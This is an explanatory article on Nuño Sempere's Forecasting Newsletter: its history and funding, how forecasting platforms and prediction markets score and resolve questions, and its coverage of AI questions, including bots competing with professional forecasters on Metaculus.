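# Nuño Sempere's Forecasting Newsletter and its coverage of AI forecasting questions

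## What the newsletter is and how the platforms it covers work

The *Forecasting Newsletter* is about judgemental forecasting, which means estimating the probabilities of events using human reasoning more than statistical models. Nuño Sempere, a Spanish forecaster and programmer, has written it since April 2020, with interruptions. Most issues report on the websites where people make such forecasts or bet on them, and usually include some of Sempere's views on what those sites should do differently.

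AI was often a small part of the newsletter. *Forecasting newsletter: June 2024* contained a handful of links about AI. These included a $120,000 contest to compare AI forecasters with people, and a bet in which Vasco Grilo paid $10,000 upfront and gets $20,000 back, adjusted for inflation, if AI does not kill everyone. Sempere also complained that one company had sent him fifteen emails about AI forecasting, and that the link led to an error page. Most of the rest of the issue covered a new exchange, US regulators and a row over a conference.

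For years, Sempere tracked who ran and funded forecasting sites and how they decided which forecasters had been right. This would have been relevant even to readers who came for the AI forecasts, because public probabilities about AI often come from the same sites that host questions on elections and wars.

### Publication history and funding

Sempere posted the first issue on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, on 30 April 2020. His profile there lists a regular issue for every month through October 2022, then a double issue for November and December. It also lists annual reviews of 2020 and 2021 and an April Fools' issue dated April 2222. He cross-posted issues to LessWrong, a related forum on rationality and AI, until April 2022. That month he announced in *Forecasting Newsletter: March 2022* that he had reached 1,000 subscribers, thanks to a plug in one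 of Spain's most-read newspapers.

Sempere then stopped publishing the newsletter. The double issue went up on the EA Forum on 9 January 2023, and his blog's 2023 index lists no other issue through March. On his LessWrong profile he writes that he used to have a newsletter with a few thousand subscribers, "but I stopped as the value of my time rose". He later restarted the newsletter but left that sentence in place.

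He was publishing again by 9 July 2024, when he wrote the June issue. He may have resumed earlier, since he says in that issue that paid subscriptions had been off "for a while". The gap therefore lasted eighteen months at most.

Open Philanthropy, the foundation that gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, supported the newsletter's second run. It made forecasting an official grant area in February 2024, as Tereick (2024) announced in *New Grantmaking Program*. Sempere disclosed in the June 2024 issue that the foundation was funding him, and added that the grant let him spend time on things he considered more valuable than the newsletter. Both *Forecasting newsletter for August 2024* and *Forecasting newsletter #4/2025*, the April 2025 issue, end with a line crediting the sponsor. The foundation renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, though Sempere kept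 using the old name.

The arrangement ended in spring 2026. In a partly paywalled issue of 17 April, *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme*, Sempere (2026) told readers that a grant related to the newsletter would not be renewed. He asked them to consider paying, because he was deciding whether he wanted to continue. At least one more issue, III/2026, followed around May for paying subscribers, with a title beginning "Vignettes from my life". It is the latest of the 64 issues counted in *Forecasting*, the newsletter's entry in the Reletter directory. Reletter still describes the newsletter as monthly, although only three issues appeared in about the first five months of 2026.

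The newsletter also became more personal over time. The March 2022 issue has the classic layout of highlights, an index, a platform-by-platform tour, a research section and a closing quotation from Calderón de la Barca. Sempere followed most links with a second one to an archived copy, which makes the old issues unusually useful as a record. By August 2024 there was a separate section on US regulators and courts. In April 2025 he opened with "What feels most alive to me this month". *Feedback loops for forecasting funding, builders' programs, corporate forecasting*, the December 2025 issue, opens with an editorial on how forecasting projects are funded. The free part of the April 2026 issue is nearly all opinion, including some on investing in Paraguay, where he lives. He explained there that readers had found his opinions the most interesting part, and that he had found them the most worth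 writing. His longest arguments about AI come from this later period.

### How an AI question works, from wording to score

Sempere writes about two kinds of site. On a forecasting platform, people enter probabilities and get a score for accuracy, without betting money. On a prediction market, they trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can serve as a probability.

Metaculus is a forecasting platform that has a large public stock of questions, runs tournaments and works with partners including the US Centers for Disease Control, according to *the state of metaculus* (2025). Good Judgment Open is the public platform of a company that grew out of psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting research. INFER is a policy-oriented US platform that was called CSET-Foretell until 2022 and later became the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Manifold is a prediction market that runs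 mainly on play money and lets any user write a question. Polymarket, which uses cryptocurrency, and Kalshi, which has a US licence, are the big real-money markets.

In *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025*, Sempere pointed readers to a Manifold question on whether an AI would get gold on any International Math Olympiad, the yearly contest for school students, by the end of 2025. He singled out the thorough resolution criteria written by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Such criteria are needed because the headline question doesn't specify how long the system may work, whether people may first translate the problems into a formal language, or who marks the proofs. Forecasters who agree about what AI can do may give different probabilities because they read those conditions differently.

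On a forecasting platform, a person who thinks an event is fairly likely might enter 70 percent and revise it as news comes in. The site combines everyone's probabilities into one published forecast, and the method it uses can affect accuracy. In March 2022 Sempere covered a review of the popular claim that superforecasters (people with outstanding records in Tetlock's tournaments) beat intelligence analysts by 30 percent. The reviewers thought a large share of that gap might come from different ways of pooling the forecasts.

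On a market, the same person buys a share that pays $1 if the answer is yes. If the share costs 70 cents, a trader who believes the chance of yes is 80 percent sees an 80 percent chance of gaining 30 cents and a 20 percent chance of losing 70 cents, for an expected profit of 10 cents. Such traders push the price up by buying until they no longer expect a profit.

How far one purchase moves the price depends on liquidity, the money available for trading in the market. In 2022, according to Sempere, Manifold provided liquidity through an automated trader called a constant product market maker. In its simplest form, this is a pool of *y* yes-shares and *n* no-shares. The program keeps the product *y* × *n* fixed and sets the price of yes at *n*/(*y* + *n*). If the pool starts with 100 of each, the price is 50 percent. When a user spends 50 units, the program adds 50 yes-shares and 50 no-shares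 to the pool, then gives the user yes-shares until the product is back at 10,000. That leaves 66.7 yes-shares and 150 no-shares, so the price rises to 69 percent. If the pool had started with 1,000 of each, the same purchase would have raised the price only to about 52 percent.

A thinly traded market's probability may reflect the views of one enthusiastic user. In 2024, the heavily traded markets were mostly not about AI. Sempere wrote in August of that year that Polymarket had $100 million in open positions and that at least 70 percent of its volume seemed to concern elections.

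The wait for a payout also distorts prices, which is a problem for AI questions that run for years. Interactive Brokers paid 4.83 percent a year on positions when it opened its forecast exchange in July 2024. At that rate, a guaranteed dollar in five years is worth about 79 cents today, so even a trader who is sure of the answer has little reason to pay more than that on a market that pays no interest.

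The question is then resolved, meaning that someone decides how it came out under rules written beforehand. In July 2025, for example, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported gold-level scores on that year's Olympiad problems, and someone had to compare those results with the rules. Who decides varies widely between platforms. When Sempere introduced Manifold in December 2021, he described a site where whoever submitted a question also decided the answer, with no appeal. Polymarket uses an outside system called UMA, in which holders of a crypto token vote on disputes. After the 2024 Venezuelan election, Polymarket first resolved its market for Nicolás Maduro and then, after a dispute, for his opponent. Sempere had the impression that people in ambiguous markets were betting on their ability to sway the vote as much as on the event. The same concern applies to questions about AI, which are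 easy to word ambiguously.

Last, the score. A common one is the Brier score, the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower is better. For a forecast of 70 percent:

- if the AI gets gold, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09;
- if it does not, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.

Always saying 50 percent earns 0.25 either way. (Some sites add up the squared errors for both answers, which doubles every figure.)

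Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but reports *p*. Their expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Only the first term depends on the report, and it is zero when *p* equals *q*. With a belief of 70 percent, an honest report has an expected score of 0.21, while exaggerating to 90 percent worsens it to 0.25. A formula under which people do best by reporting their true probability is called a proper scoring rule. This assumes that the forecaster wants the best expected score, but prizes can give people other aims, a problem Sempere has written about at length.

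A score on one question is very weak evidence of accuracy, since a 70 percent forecast should miss three times in ten. Comparisons need many questions, preferably the same ones for each platform. In June 2025, Sempere discussed a comparison by the site Brier.fyi, which had given Manifold a D. He accepted that real-money markets tend to be more accurate than Manifold on the same question. But he thought the grade was unfair, because Manifold's probabilities were still calibrated (events it put at 70 percent happened about 70 percent of the time) and he could create a market there on whatever he wanted to know. Being able to create markets is an advantage for AI forecasting, where many of the interesting questions have no real-money market.

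### Sempere's stakes in the field

Sempere takes part in most of what he reports on. He started out forecasting on Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell, then worked mainly through Samotsvety, a small forecasting group. On his forum profiles he quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote that the group won the CSET-Foretell competition "by an absolutely obscene margin", with a relative Brier score around twice as good as the next team's. A relative score compares forecasters with others on the same questions, so nobody gains by picking easy ones. Sempere has also covered Samotsvety's work in the newsletter. In March 2022 he reported the group's estimate that a well-informed Londoner had a 24 in a million chance of being caught in a nuclear explosion over the following month. He included an expert's criticism and pointed readers to the group's reply.

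He also built Metaforecast, a search tool that gathers predictions from many platforms, while working at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a research non-profit. It had just over 15,000 views a month in spring 2022, and *metaforecast.org*, an index entry on the tool, lists it as still online and occasionally maintained in June 2025. Metaforecast rates the quality of the predictions it collects, so Sempere rates the platforms he also reports on. In March 2022 he lowered his ratings for Polymarket because he suspected it was paying people to trade back and forth to inflate its volume. He later marked the accusation as wrong in the newsletter issue itself.

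Alexander, who gave that praise, was also a funder. According to his note on the award, the grant was $10,000 for Metaforecast and an associated bot. Manifold's founders received $20,000 in the same round of grants. Sempere listed both awards in his December 2021 issue and named himself as a recipient.

Since 2024 Sempere has worked mainly on Sentinel, a group that watches for global catastrophes and publishes weekly risk estimates. He is its head of foresight. By December 2025 the group had raised $500,000 and was reading Reddit and Twitter on a fairly large scale for early signs of trouble. Sentinel competes with the platforms in a small way. In August 2024 Sempere called it a "medium-sized win" that his team had outperformed Metaculus by giving a 60 percent chance that the World Health Organization would declare monkeypox an emergency. In June 2025 he also launched a service that sells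 answers from elite forecasters for $20 to $1,000 a question.

Sempere was open about most of these ties, and much of his knowledge came from them. The influence of the funding is harder to judge. He publicly criticised Open Philanthropy before and during the grant, and his June 2024 disclosure comes directly after a complaint about how Moskovitz was steering the effective altruism community. But when he introduced the paywalled part of the April 2026 issue, on the foundation's forecasting grants, he wrote that he felt "a bit more free to speak now".

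## The annual reviews of 2020 and 2021

Sempere wrote only two annual reviews, for 2020 and 2021. A third would have been due around January 2023, just as he stopped publishing, and he didn't resume the reviews when the newsletter came back. AI is a small part of both. The 2020 review is mostly about Covid and the US election, and the 2021 review is mostly about money and the American government.

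### AI in the 2020 review

Sempere wrote *2020: Forecasting in Review* ten months into the newsletter and gave its eight chapters titles adapted from Star Wars films. He discusses AI mainly in "Return of the Machine Learning", which he begins by warning that he is not an AI researcher. He also mentions it briefly in the chapter on Metaculus, where he announces a tournament on AI progress with $50,000 in prizes. The first round had just opened, and its fairly specific questions would resolve in about six months.

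Sempere highly praised CSET-Foretell, calling its researchers "gratifyingly superb" at splitting big questions into small ones. Nobody can score a forecast on whether China is overtaking the US in AI, because people will disagree about the answer even afterwards. But researchers can pick measurable signs of it and ask forecasters about each one. He mentioned that he was the site's top-ranked forecaster at the time, so he knew the questions well and also had some reason to like them.

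He was less pleased with Good Judgment. The company had joined a new government research tournament, but he could find little good public information about its other work. He also thought the software behind its public site had not improved, while Metaculus and others had added features such as letting people forecast a range of values instead of a yes or no.

On when advanced AI might arrive, Sempere listed five kinds of research:

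- estimating how many computations per second a human performs, and when machines will match that;
- checking how often past technologies made sudden jumps, and how big the jumps were;
- asking experts or well-informed crowds;
- paying forecasters for accurate predictions about AI timelines;
- checking how predictions about technology made ten or more years ago turned out.

He didn't rank these or give a date of his own. The Metaculus tournament is closest to the fourth, although most of its questions were about near-term indicators, not the arrival of advanced AI.

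The chapter's main idea is that forecasting methods lie on a spectrum, depending on how much data there is. Human judgement is at one end, for complex questions where data is scarce or nobody has gathered it. Sempere's example was whether a firm or a paid backup driver would face criminal charges in the US over a self-driving car accident within the next six months. He suggested a rough calculation with made-up numbers. Ordinary data analysis is in the middle, such as predicting a mid-sized company's sales from past sales. Machine learning on vast datasets is at the other end, as in Amazon's product recommendations.

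He thought a good forecaster could gain by switching between human judgement, data analysis and machine learning. With only a few data points, he sometimes did better by guessing and adding uncertainty than other people did by fitting a line. Conversely, someone who pooled sales data from millions of companies could train a better model than any one company's analysts could. He saw machine learning moving into data analysis, and data analysis moving into human judgement. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, interested him because its basic task is to predict how a text will continue. He tested it on forecasting and found its predictions "so far pretty terrible".

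### How the AI progress tournament turned out

Open Philanthropy had commissioned the tournament's questions. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023), published on the foundation's website, assesses the tournament and presents the conclusions as Prieto's own, not the foundation's. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously.

Forecasters on these questions mostly predicted a number, such as a benchmark score, by spreading probability over a range. Prieto used the log score, which is higher when a forecaster has put more probability near the true value. Spreading probability evenly over the whole range scores zero, which counts as chance. Metaculus's combined forecasts on these questions averaged 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved questions of this type on the site. About 70 percent of the combined forecasts on these questions beat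 chance. Prieto wrote that Metaculus "narrowly beats chance".

Prieto tested whether the crowd had expected too much or too little progress by checking where each true value fell within the forecast. If forecasts are unbiased, then over many questions a tenth of the true values should fall in the lowest tenth of the predicted distribution, another tenth in the next, and so on. He found no evidence of bias across all the questions together, but forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers. Their forecasts of economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were slightly too high, but chance could explain the difference.

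This is a problem for the approach Sempere had praised. Splitting a large question into measurable parts makes it possible to score forecasters, but someone has to choose parts that are relevant to the large question, and Prieto doubted that all of these were. One computing question was about the combined power of the world's top 500 supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations, and some of the best have no graphics chips. Paper counts over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. I therefore put more weight on the benchmark result than on the pooled finding of no bias.

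Prize money did not obviously improve accuracy either. In an earlier, less public series of Metaculus questions on AI, a mix of top forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.766 on the same kind of score, though there were only 11 questions and they may have been easier. Prieto also noted that most of the tournament's forecasts came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon after, so they show how well people predicted a calmer period.

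### The 2021 review and forecasters' pay

In the 2021 review, AI appears mainly in the reading list, where Sempere gave each AI item a sentence at most. He recommended *What 2026 looks like*, in which Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, extrapolated the performance of models like GPT-3 year by year. He also listed Ben Snodin's attempt to think through AI timelines and a set of conversations on future AI capabilities from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. He highlighted one of the conversations, on technology forecasting and whether progress will be gradual.

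The review's main argument concerns the financial incentives around prediction markets, which help explain why questions on AI attract so little skilled effort. Investors had put millions into new prediction markets, hoping to own the next DraftKings, a sports betting company once worth $20 billion. To attract users, the new companies subsidised trading, for example by opening markets at the wrong odds so that traders could profit from correcting them. Sempere expected the companies to end the subsidies and start profiting from their users. Relying on users for profit favours topics with mass appeal, like sports and celebrities, over war, politics or technology. Good forecasters then go where they can earn more. Some had trained on Metaculus and moved to Polymarket, where the best made far more.

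He gave these rough figures for what forecasting platforms paid:

| Platform | Rewards |
|---|---|
| Metaculus | about $1,000 per tournament |
| Hypermind, a commercial forecasting site | about $5,000 per tournament |
| Replication Markets, on whether published studies would replicate | about $150,000 in total, over 10 to 20 rounds |
| CSET-Foretell | $120,000 a year, or $200 per forecaster per month |

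Sempere then gave an example that contains an arithmetic slip. He wrote that if ten forecasters share $1,000 in a tournament with ten questions, each gets $10. Each would actually get $100, or $10 per question. He went on to say that anyone who spends more than an hour on a question earns less than the minimum wage. That is roughly right because it uses the per-question figure, though at the US federal minimum of $7.25 an hour, the break-even point is about 83 minutes.

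The AI progress tournament had fifty times the prize money of that example, but the average pay per person was similar. Its $50,000 was spread over 111 questions, or about $450 per question. With 25 to 100 people forecasting on each, that averages $4.50 to $18 per person per question.

Sempere cited individual prediction markets with more than $100,000 in trading volume, and wrote that top predictors could make a comfortable living. Trading volume doesn't measure income, though, because apart from subsidies, traders can only win what other traders lose. The average trader may well earn less than the average Metaculus forecaster. His argument holds for the most skilled people, whom he was worried about losing. His best example was a top earner on Replication Markets, who made around $10,000 after a lot of work on automated trading tools. Sempere thought the same work would have paid much better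 on Polymarket or in a programming job.

As remedies, he proposed paying forecasters more or subsidising liquidity in markets on questions of general value. He imagined a large funder such as Open Philanthropy providing the subsidy, between $300 and a few thousand dollars per market, and also paying something to the company running the market. The company would then earn its money from people who want the probabilities and depend less on bettors who lose. He returned to subsidised markets in 2026, this time on AI.

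The main objection came from a reader who accepted Sempere's bleak history but not his explanation. Sempere had blamed much of the trouble on the US government, which had closed or fined prediction markets and made little use of forecasters. He thought Metaculus used points partly because a real-money version would have meant exhausting bureaucracy. The reader asked why no other country had done better, since China is ambitious and Taiwan or Singapore could have tried. The reader's suggested answers included a shared elite culture, a universal dislike of holding leaders to their word, and the difficulty of finding customers who will pay for information.

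Sempere replied that the two most plausible explanations were that governments just aren't that competent and that prediction markets weren't ready, but he admitted he didn't know how to tell the hypotheses apart. Later events favour the reader's point about customers. By December 2025, Polymarket had US approval to operate and investors valued Kalshi at $11 billion, but much of the legal fighting was over sports contracts. Legal access brought in a lot of money, and much of it went where Sempere had predicted.

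### AI forecasters from GPT-3 to the Metaculus Cup

Five years after testing GPT-3, Sempere was still waiting for "some startup automating human forecasting away". In the December 2025 issue, *Feedback loops for forecasting funding, builders' programs, corporate forecasting*, he wrote that this was taking a long time and kept getting pushed back by a couple of months.

The best evidence then available supported his view. Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI forecasting programs, or bots, answer the same questions as a team of its professional forecasters. It hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them, and combines each team's answers, using the median for yes-or-no questions. The score compares how much probability each team gave to what happened. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse. On a yes-or-no question, the bots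 would score about −20 if they gave the right answer a 65 percent chance and the professionals gave it 80 percent.

| Round | Bot team's average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Through mid-2025 the bots showed no clear sign of catching up. The gap nearly closed in the round that began in January 2026, just after Sempere's remark. On the 99 questions that both teams answered that spring, Metaculus put the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap at −4.87 to 2.37, which includes zero. The professionals did better on 64 percent of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

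The summer result was even closer, with the professionals leading by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The p-value was 0.935, so if the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about 94 percent of the time. Professionals still held the top four places in Wilson's individual rankings and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring.

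AI did even better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines. In the spring 2026 Cup, an AI from the start-up Preseen came third, behind two humans, according to Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten). In September an AI won the Cup for the first time, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026). The Cup is weaker evidence than the team comparison because it has only about fifty questions and luck strongly affects who wins.

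These bots do much more than continue a text, which was all GPT-3 could do when Sempere tried it. Metaculus gives its own bots a summary of recent news and tells them to consider how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, and what could lead to a yes or a no before giving a probability. The winning bot in the spring tournament ran several kinds of web research in parallel and combined the results of repeated runs.

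Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best humans. He changed his mind in August 2026, when AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in the ongoing summer Cup. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) argued that people often use judgement because proper analysis would take too long, whereas an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. This fits Sempere's spectrum rather well, since Sempere had reserved human judgement partly for questions where nobody had gathered the data, and gathering data now takes much less effort.

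In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a test called ForecastBench that compares AI systems with superforecasters, announced a likely draw in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, a company Sempere had once criticised for publishing so little, disputed this in *Not So Fast*. It argued that an AI anchored to market prices will move whenever the market does, even when the right response to the news is to do nothing. It also reported that language models hadn't equalled its superforecasters in client work, though it conceded that the sample was small. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome. It also cited Metaculus's professionals as leading "by a large margin", which was no longer true in 2026.

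Its point about short-term questions is harder to dismiss, because the spring questions on Metaculus all resolved by May 2026 and so are weak evidence of how well a bot would forecast AI progress over five or ten years. Conditional questions, about how one event would change the chance of another, are another gap. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) considers AI equal to or better than top humans on traditional questions, but lists conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges.

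## Reporting and criticism of AI questions on the forecasting platforms

Between his annual reviews, Sempere reported monthly on the forecasting platforms. He wrote far more about how they worked than about what their users predicted. In six issues from March 2021 to May 2022, he discussed AI questions from only one platform, the commercial forecasting site Hypermind. He mentioned none from Metaculus, Good Judgment Open, or Manifold, which opened in late 2021.

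### AI in the ordinary issues

In the March 2021 *Forecasting newsletter*, Sempere mentioned Hypermind's tournament on the state of AI in 2030 in one sentence, noting its "relatively low rewards of $3000". He wrote more in the May 2021 issue because Hypermind was trying a new way of combining forecasts. Forecasters gave their own prediction and also guessed what the crowd would predict, and the site then gave more weight to answers that proved more popular than forecasters had guessed. For numerical questions, Hypermind divided the range of answers into bins and ignored any probability below 5 percent that a forecaster assigned to a bin. Sempere thought ignoring these probabilities was a particularly bad idea for AI in 2030, since the unlikely outcomes might have the biggest impact.

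In the April 2021 *Forecasting newsletter*, Sempere mentioned AI only when linking to two government documents, a draft EU law on AI and a US intelligence report on the world in 2040. The report listed runaway AI among possible existential risks. Sempere had expected it to give probabilities, because the office that produced it also oversees the agency that ran the original superforecasting research, but it gave scenarios instead.

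In the May 2022 *Forecasting newsletter*, Sempere objected to INFER's talk of a "race for AI dominance". He would want the US to win such a race against China, but would much rather there were no race. He understood how this language might appeal to Republicans worried about national security, but thought it made less adversarial approaches harder to see. He didn't report what INFER's forecasters expected to happen.

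In the same issue, he relayed a complaint from Jotto, an experienced Metaculus user, about the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Jotto wrote that Yudkowsky had implied he had a great forecasting record without having published enough clear, numerical predictions for anyone to check that claim.

Because of its long pause, the newsletter had no coverage of AI questions for most of the year after ChatGPT's release.

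### Metaculus's AGI date in April 2022

April 2022 is a good month for checking what Sempere left out. On 12 April, Leong (2022) reported on the EA Forum, in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, that Metaculus's predicted date for the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) had moved six years closer, to 2036. By the time Scott Alexander published *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) on his blog Astral Codex Ten, the predicted date was 2033. He wrote that everyone had been talking about the question, and that this was the sharpest correction in its two-year history.

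Sempere didn't mention it. His highlights in the April 2022 *Forecasting newsletter* were a US government centre for pandemic forecasting, a tournament on existential risk, and Manifold's decision to publish its code. In his survey of the platforms, the only item about Metaculus forecasts was an article by Basil Halperin on monetary policy in 2050.

Alexander connected the drop with three recent AI results: the image generator DALL-E 2, the language model PaLM, and Chinchilla, a paper suggesting that developers had been training their models inefficiently. But these didn't seem to him like bigger advances than GPT-3. He also wondered whether the mood on LessWrong had contributed, since many Metaculus forecasters read the site and Yudkowsky had just published a very pessimistic post there.

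Halperin, who wrote the monetary policy article, asked under Leong's post whether existing forecasters had changed their minds or new ones had arrived with earlier dates. The number of forecasters had risen from 284 to 354 in a month. If the published date were a simple median and all 70 newcomers expected AGI sooner than everyone else, the median would fall to about the 38th percentile of the old forecasts, which could be several years earlier. Metaculus also gave recent forecasts more weight, so newcomers could have moved the date further.

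Other commenters pointed out that the date had been 2032 in August 2020 before rising to 2047 in October 2021, and that the question required one system to do four tasks that AI could already almost do. There were good reasons not to treat the drop as important evidence, but readers who relied on the newsletter for AI forecasts would have missed the month's most discussed one.

The existential risk tournament covered AI. Sempere thought its forecasts might give the UN and other large organisations something to cite, but he disliked that it rewarded forecasters for predicting what other forecasters would say, which gave them no direct incentive to predict reality. The organisers had a difficult problem, since they could not award a prize for correctly predicting human extinction.

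### Partners, errors and the "30 percent" claim

In the March 2022 *Forecasting newsletter*, Sempere observed that platforms tended to have institutional partners or be nice to use, but generally not both. He attributed this to older sites having worse technology but more time to find partners. He usually favoured the sites with better technology because he expected them to experiment faster and keep more users. The evidence from the rest of 2022 was mixed. Manifold kept adding features quickly, but by summer he reported that its user growth had stalled. INFER, which had ties to policymakers, received $8 million from Open Philanthropy.

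In autumn 2022, Sempere gave only one line to the news that Metaculus had wrongly resolved a question on whether there would be a nuclear detonation in Ukraine by 2023. The error may have been a simple slip, but if a site can get that question wrong, we should expect more trouble with questions about whether an AI counts as general.

Sempere pressed Good Judgment harder. In March 2022 he covered a review of the claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30 percent. The review found that a prediction market of forecasters had done about as well as one of analysts. Good Judgment's chief executive replied that it was difficult to draw conclusions when most of the research cited didn't include superforecasters. Sempere answered that this seemed inconsistent with the 30 percent claim on the company's website. The chief executive had a point, since a study without superforecasters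 can't show that they are no better than analysts, but such a study can't support the 30 percent claim either.

### Scores that reward bad forecasts

Sempere's most detailed criticism of the platforms is *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021), an academic paper he wrote with Alex Lawsen. It describes how forecasters could climb the rankings without helping anyone who wanted accurate probabilities.

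Some of the problems affect even people who report their true beliefs. If a site ranks people by their average Brier score (where lower is better), someone with an average of 0.09 has an incentive to skip every question with a true probability between 10 and 90 percent, because even a perfect forecast on those questions has an expected score worse than 0.09. Metaculus's points had the opposite effect, because they rewarded making many predictions. One author, a top-50 Metaculus forecaster, thought someone could reach the top 100 within a few months by copying the crowd's median on every question. People who do this rarely update their forecasts, so they slow the crowd's response to news.

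Forecasters also had a reason to keep what they knew to themselves. After the first round of Metaculus's AI progress tournament, the organisers began requiring at least three comments from each participant. A top-ten Metaculus forecaster reported commenting less over time after realising "that it's better for me not to share". CSET-Foretell's paid forecasters had the same incentive, since their scores depended on beating the crowd. When someone raised this in 2021, CSET-Foretell responded with what Sempere called "an impassioned appeal to the better angels of our nature", which he thought had worked to some extent.

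Prizes for the top places can make it worthwhile to enter a probability that nobody believes. For example, a contest might have a single question and a prize for only the best score, with eleven forecasters who all believe the chance of yes is 70 percent.

- If everyone is honest, they all tie, and a random draw gives each a 1-in-11 chance of the prize.
- If one person reports 99 percent and the rest report 70 percent, that person wins whenever the answer is yes, which is 70 percent of the time.

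The exaggerator's expected Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.7 × 0.01² + 0.3 × 0.99² = 0.294, but the prize doesn't depend on the expected score. Exaggerating isn't always the best plan, though, because if the other ten all forecast 100 percent, an honest forecaster would win alone whenever the answer was no.

Sempere and Lawsen used simulations to estimate the effect in larger contests. In one simulation, a perfect forecaster competed against 30 weaker ones on five questions, using Metaculus's scoring rule. Honest forecasts put the perfect forecaster in the top three 13.46 percent of the time. Distorting one forecast raised this to 16.2 percent, and distorting two to 17.3 percent. The incentive to distort forecasts was much weaker in contests with more than about ten questions, so it probably did less harm in the 111-question AI progress tournament than the reluctance to share.

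In a simulation with ten yes-or-no questions, skilled forecasters who moved their forecast on their most uncertain question to 0 or 100 percent reached the top five most often. Honest skilled forecasters reached it least often of the four types, behind unskilled ones who got lucky.

The paper's main result is that Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell used a scoring rule that wasn't proper, meaning that people could improve their expected score by lying. The sites averaged a forecaster's score over the time a question was open. If a question resolved early, they averaged over that shorter time. Suppose an event has a 10 percent chance of happening in two weeks, and otherwise the question resolves as no after a year. The first two weeks are the whole question if the event happens, but only 2/52 of it if not. Someone who reports *p* for those two weeks, and zero afterwards, has an expected score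 of

0.1(1 − *p*)² + 0.9 × (2/52)*p*².

This is lowest at about 74 percent, so a forecaster who believes the probability is 10 percent gets the best expected score by reporting 74 percent. The paper also gives a more extreme example, in which the event has a 1 percent chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question. It mistakenly gives the best report as 99.86 percent. The same method yields about 88 percent, which is still absurdly high. Many AI questions work this way, because a company can announce a breakthrough on any day, but nobody can be sure the answer is no until the deadline.

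Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the problem and had raised it during the original government tournament, but the other participants had voted against a correction. The company's private platform for superforecasters used a proper rule. However, the company recruited superforecasters from the top 2 percent on the public site, so the public site's improper rule could still affect who got the title. Sempere and Lawsen guessed that the effect on Good Judgment's published results was small.

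An easy fix is to weight the score by the time the question was originally due to stay open. In the example, the first two weeks then count for 2/52 whichever way the question resolves, and the best forecast to report is 10 percent. Metaculus already did this, though it confused new users, who got fewer points when a question resolved early.

For prizes, Sempere and Lawsen proposed a lottery in which better scores earn more tickets. If each of the eleven forecasters got tickets in proportion to one minus their Brier score, exaggerating to 99 percent would reduce the chance of winning from 9.1 to 7.0 percent. The formula isn't perfect, since reporting 58 percent would raise the chance to 9.3 percent, and they acknowledged that choosing the right one was hard. They also suggested using more questions, making everyone answer all of them, and paying groups for their joint accuracy so that members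 would share information. Under another of their rules, each forecaster's payment depends partly on the crowd's accuracy, so the organiser can't know the total cost in advance. In April 2022 Sempere announced three more papers on rules that reward collaboration, which he said were not quite ready for use.

Metaculus has since changed how it scores some tournaments. Wilson and Bash mainly used "spot peer scores" to analyse its contests between bots and professionals. These scores compare everyone's forecasts on a question at one set time. This removes the advantage of forecasting for longer or on easy questions, but forecasters still gain by knowing something others don't. The issue also matters for testing AI forecasters, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) cites Sempere and Lawsen's paper.

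### Obstacles to forecasting AI

Better scoring wouldn't solve every problem with forecasting AI. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere (2023) explained why he thought AI was difficult to forecast. He wrote the essay in November, while the newsletter was paused, with early input from his Samotsvety teammate Misha Yagudin.

Several of the obstacles come from long timescales. People who forecast decades ahead get little feedback, and habits that work over a few months, such as expecting no change, may not work over decades. If a pandemic has a 2 percent chance of starting each year, it will take 50 years on average to arrive, and until then someone who always says zero will score slightly better than someone who says 2 percent.

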